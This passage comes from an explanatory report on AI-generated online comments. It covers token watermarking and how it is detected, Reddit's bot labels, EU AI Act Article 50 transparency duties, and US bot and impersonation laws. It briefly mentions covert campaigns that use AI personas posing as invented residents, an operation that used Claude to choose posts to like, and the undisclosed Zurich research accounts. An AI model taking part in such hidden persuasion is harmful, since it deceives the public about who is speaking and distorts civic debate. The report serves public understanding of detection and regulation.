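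Providers can also mark their output. A comment box accepts only text, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In one common design, software uses a secret key to label about half of the possible tokens "green" before each word and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens, which should make up about half of ordinary text.

Suppose 70% of the tokens in a marked text are green. Ordinary text would have at least 14 green tokens out of 20 about 6% of the time by chance, but at least 140 out of 200 less than once in a million texts. The provider can therefore calculate a watermark's false-flag rate in advance, but reliable detection needs more text than most comments contain. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make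 the writing worse.

### Reddit's rules on bots

Huffman announced Reddit's current policy on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that accounts using automation in permitted ways have carried an [App] label on their profiles since 31 March. TechSpot compares the label to those for good bots on X. Reddit asks an account to prove it has a human owner only if the account shows signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, and may restrict accounts that fail. The company already removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day.

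The label is for automated accounts, so it doesn't cover a person who posts chatbot-written comments by hand. Individual forums can set stricter rules. Ho (2025), a journalist who covered the Zurich experiment, notes that r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-generated content as well as bots, though its moderators learned of the Zurich accounts only from the researchers.

### The European Union's transparency duties

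Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies and other organisations to disclose some uses of AI. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this grace period is over. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

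The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use one professionally. Three of its duties matter for generated comments.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | Providers | Replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent; cases where it is obvious |
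| Mark output so that software can identify it | Providers | Likes and other browser actions; light editing of a user's own text |
| Visibly label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Private individuals; text that a human has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. AI agents must also disclose whom they act for. An organisation that builds a bot for its own use counts as a provider, so the duty to disclose will often fall on the people running a covert campaign. These people are also the least likely to comply, and the authorities can't fine them without finding them first.

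The labelling duty could apply to political comments. If a company posted generated comments from invented residents about a plan to close a street in Dublin, it would probably have to label them, because the guidelines count opinions on local politics and public administration as matters of public interest. However, the guidelines' examples are mostly articles, reports and official notices. The company would be unlikely to qualify for the exception for reviewed text, which requires someone to check the facts and take legal responsibility for the publication. The guidelines expect that person or organisation to be publicly identifiable. A resident who posted such comments in a personal capacity would have no duty to label them.

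The Act has a larger gap for writing that imitates a real person. Its rule on deepfakes covers only images, audio and video, so a comment in that person's style is not a deepfake, however accurate the imitation. The duties in the table may still apply to the comment, and data-protection law covers the profile used to write it.

The marking rules also do not cover likes. Before the guidelines came out, GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argued that the Act probably requires labels on agents' browser actions, partly to help people distinguish AI activity from real human opinion. The Commission decided that such actions do not need marking, so the operation that used Claude to decide which posts to like would not have had to mark the likes.

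Article 50 does not require platforms to label content that they merely carry, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt, but ethical standards and data-protection law still apply to them. Police can use undercover AI personas where a law authorises it. These readings all come from non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

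### Bot and impersonation laws in the United States

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, has applied since 2019. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are almost entirely automated. The law therefore doesn't cover comments that a person posts by hand, or most arguments about policy. For example, the emails to the Los Angeles air-quality board were about one of its decisions, not an election.

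Another California law, section 528.5 of the Penal Code, makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without their consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The law applies whether or not a model wrote the words, but it doesn't cover imitations of invented people. Prosecutors must also prove the impersonator's purpose, which may be difficult if the impersonator only wanted to add names to a petition.

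A 2024 rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, bans reviews and testimonials about products and services by customers who do not exist, including AI-generated ones. An invented American who complains online about data centres and electricity bills is not reviewing a product, impersonating anyone or, outside an election campaign, trying to influence a vote, so none of these three rules would clearly apply.
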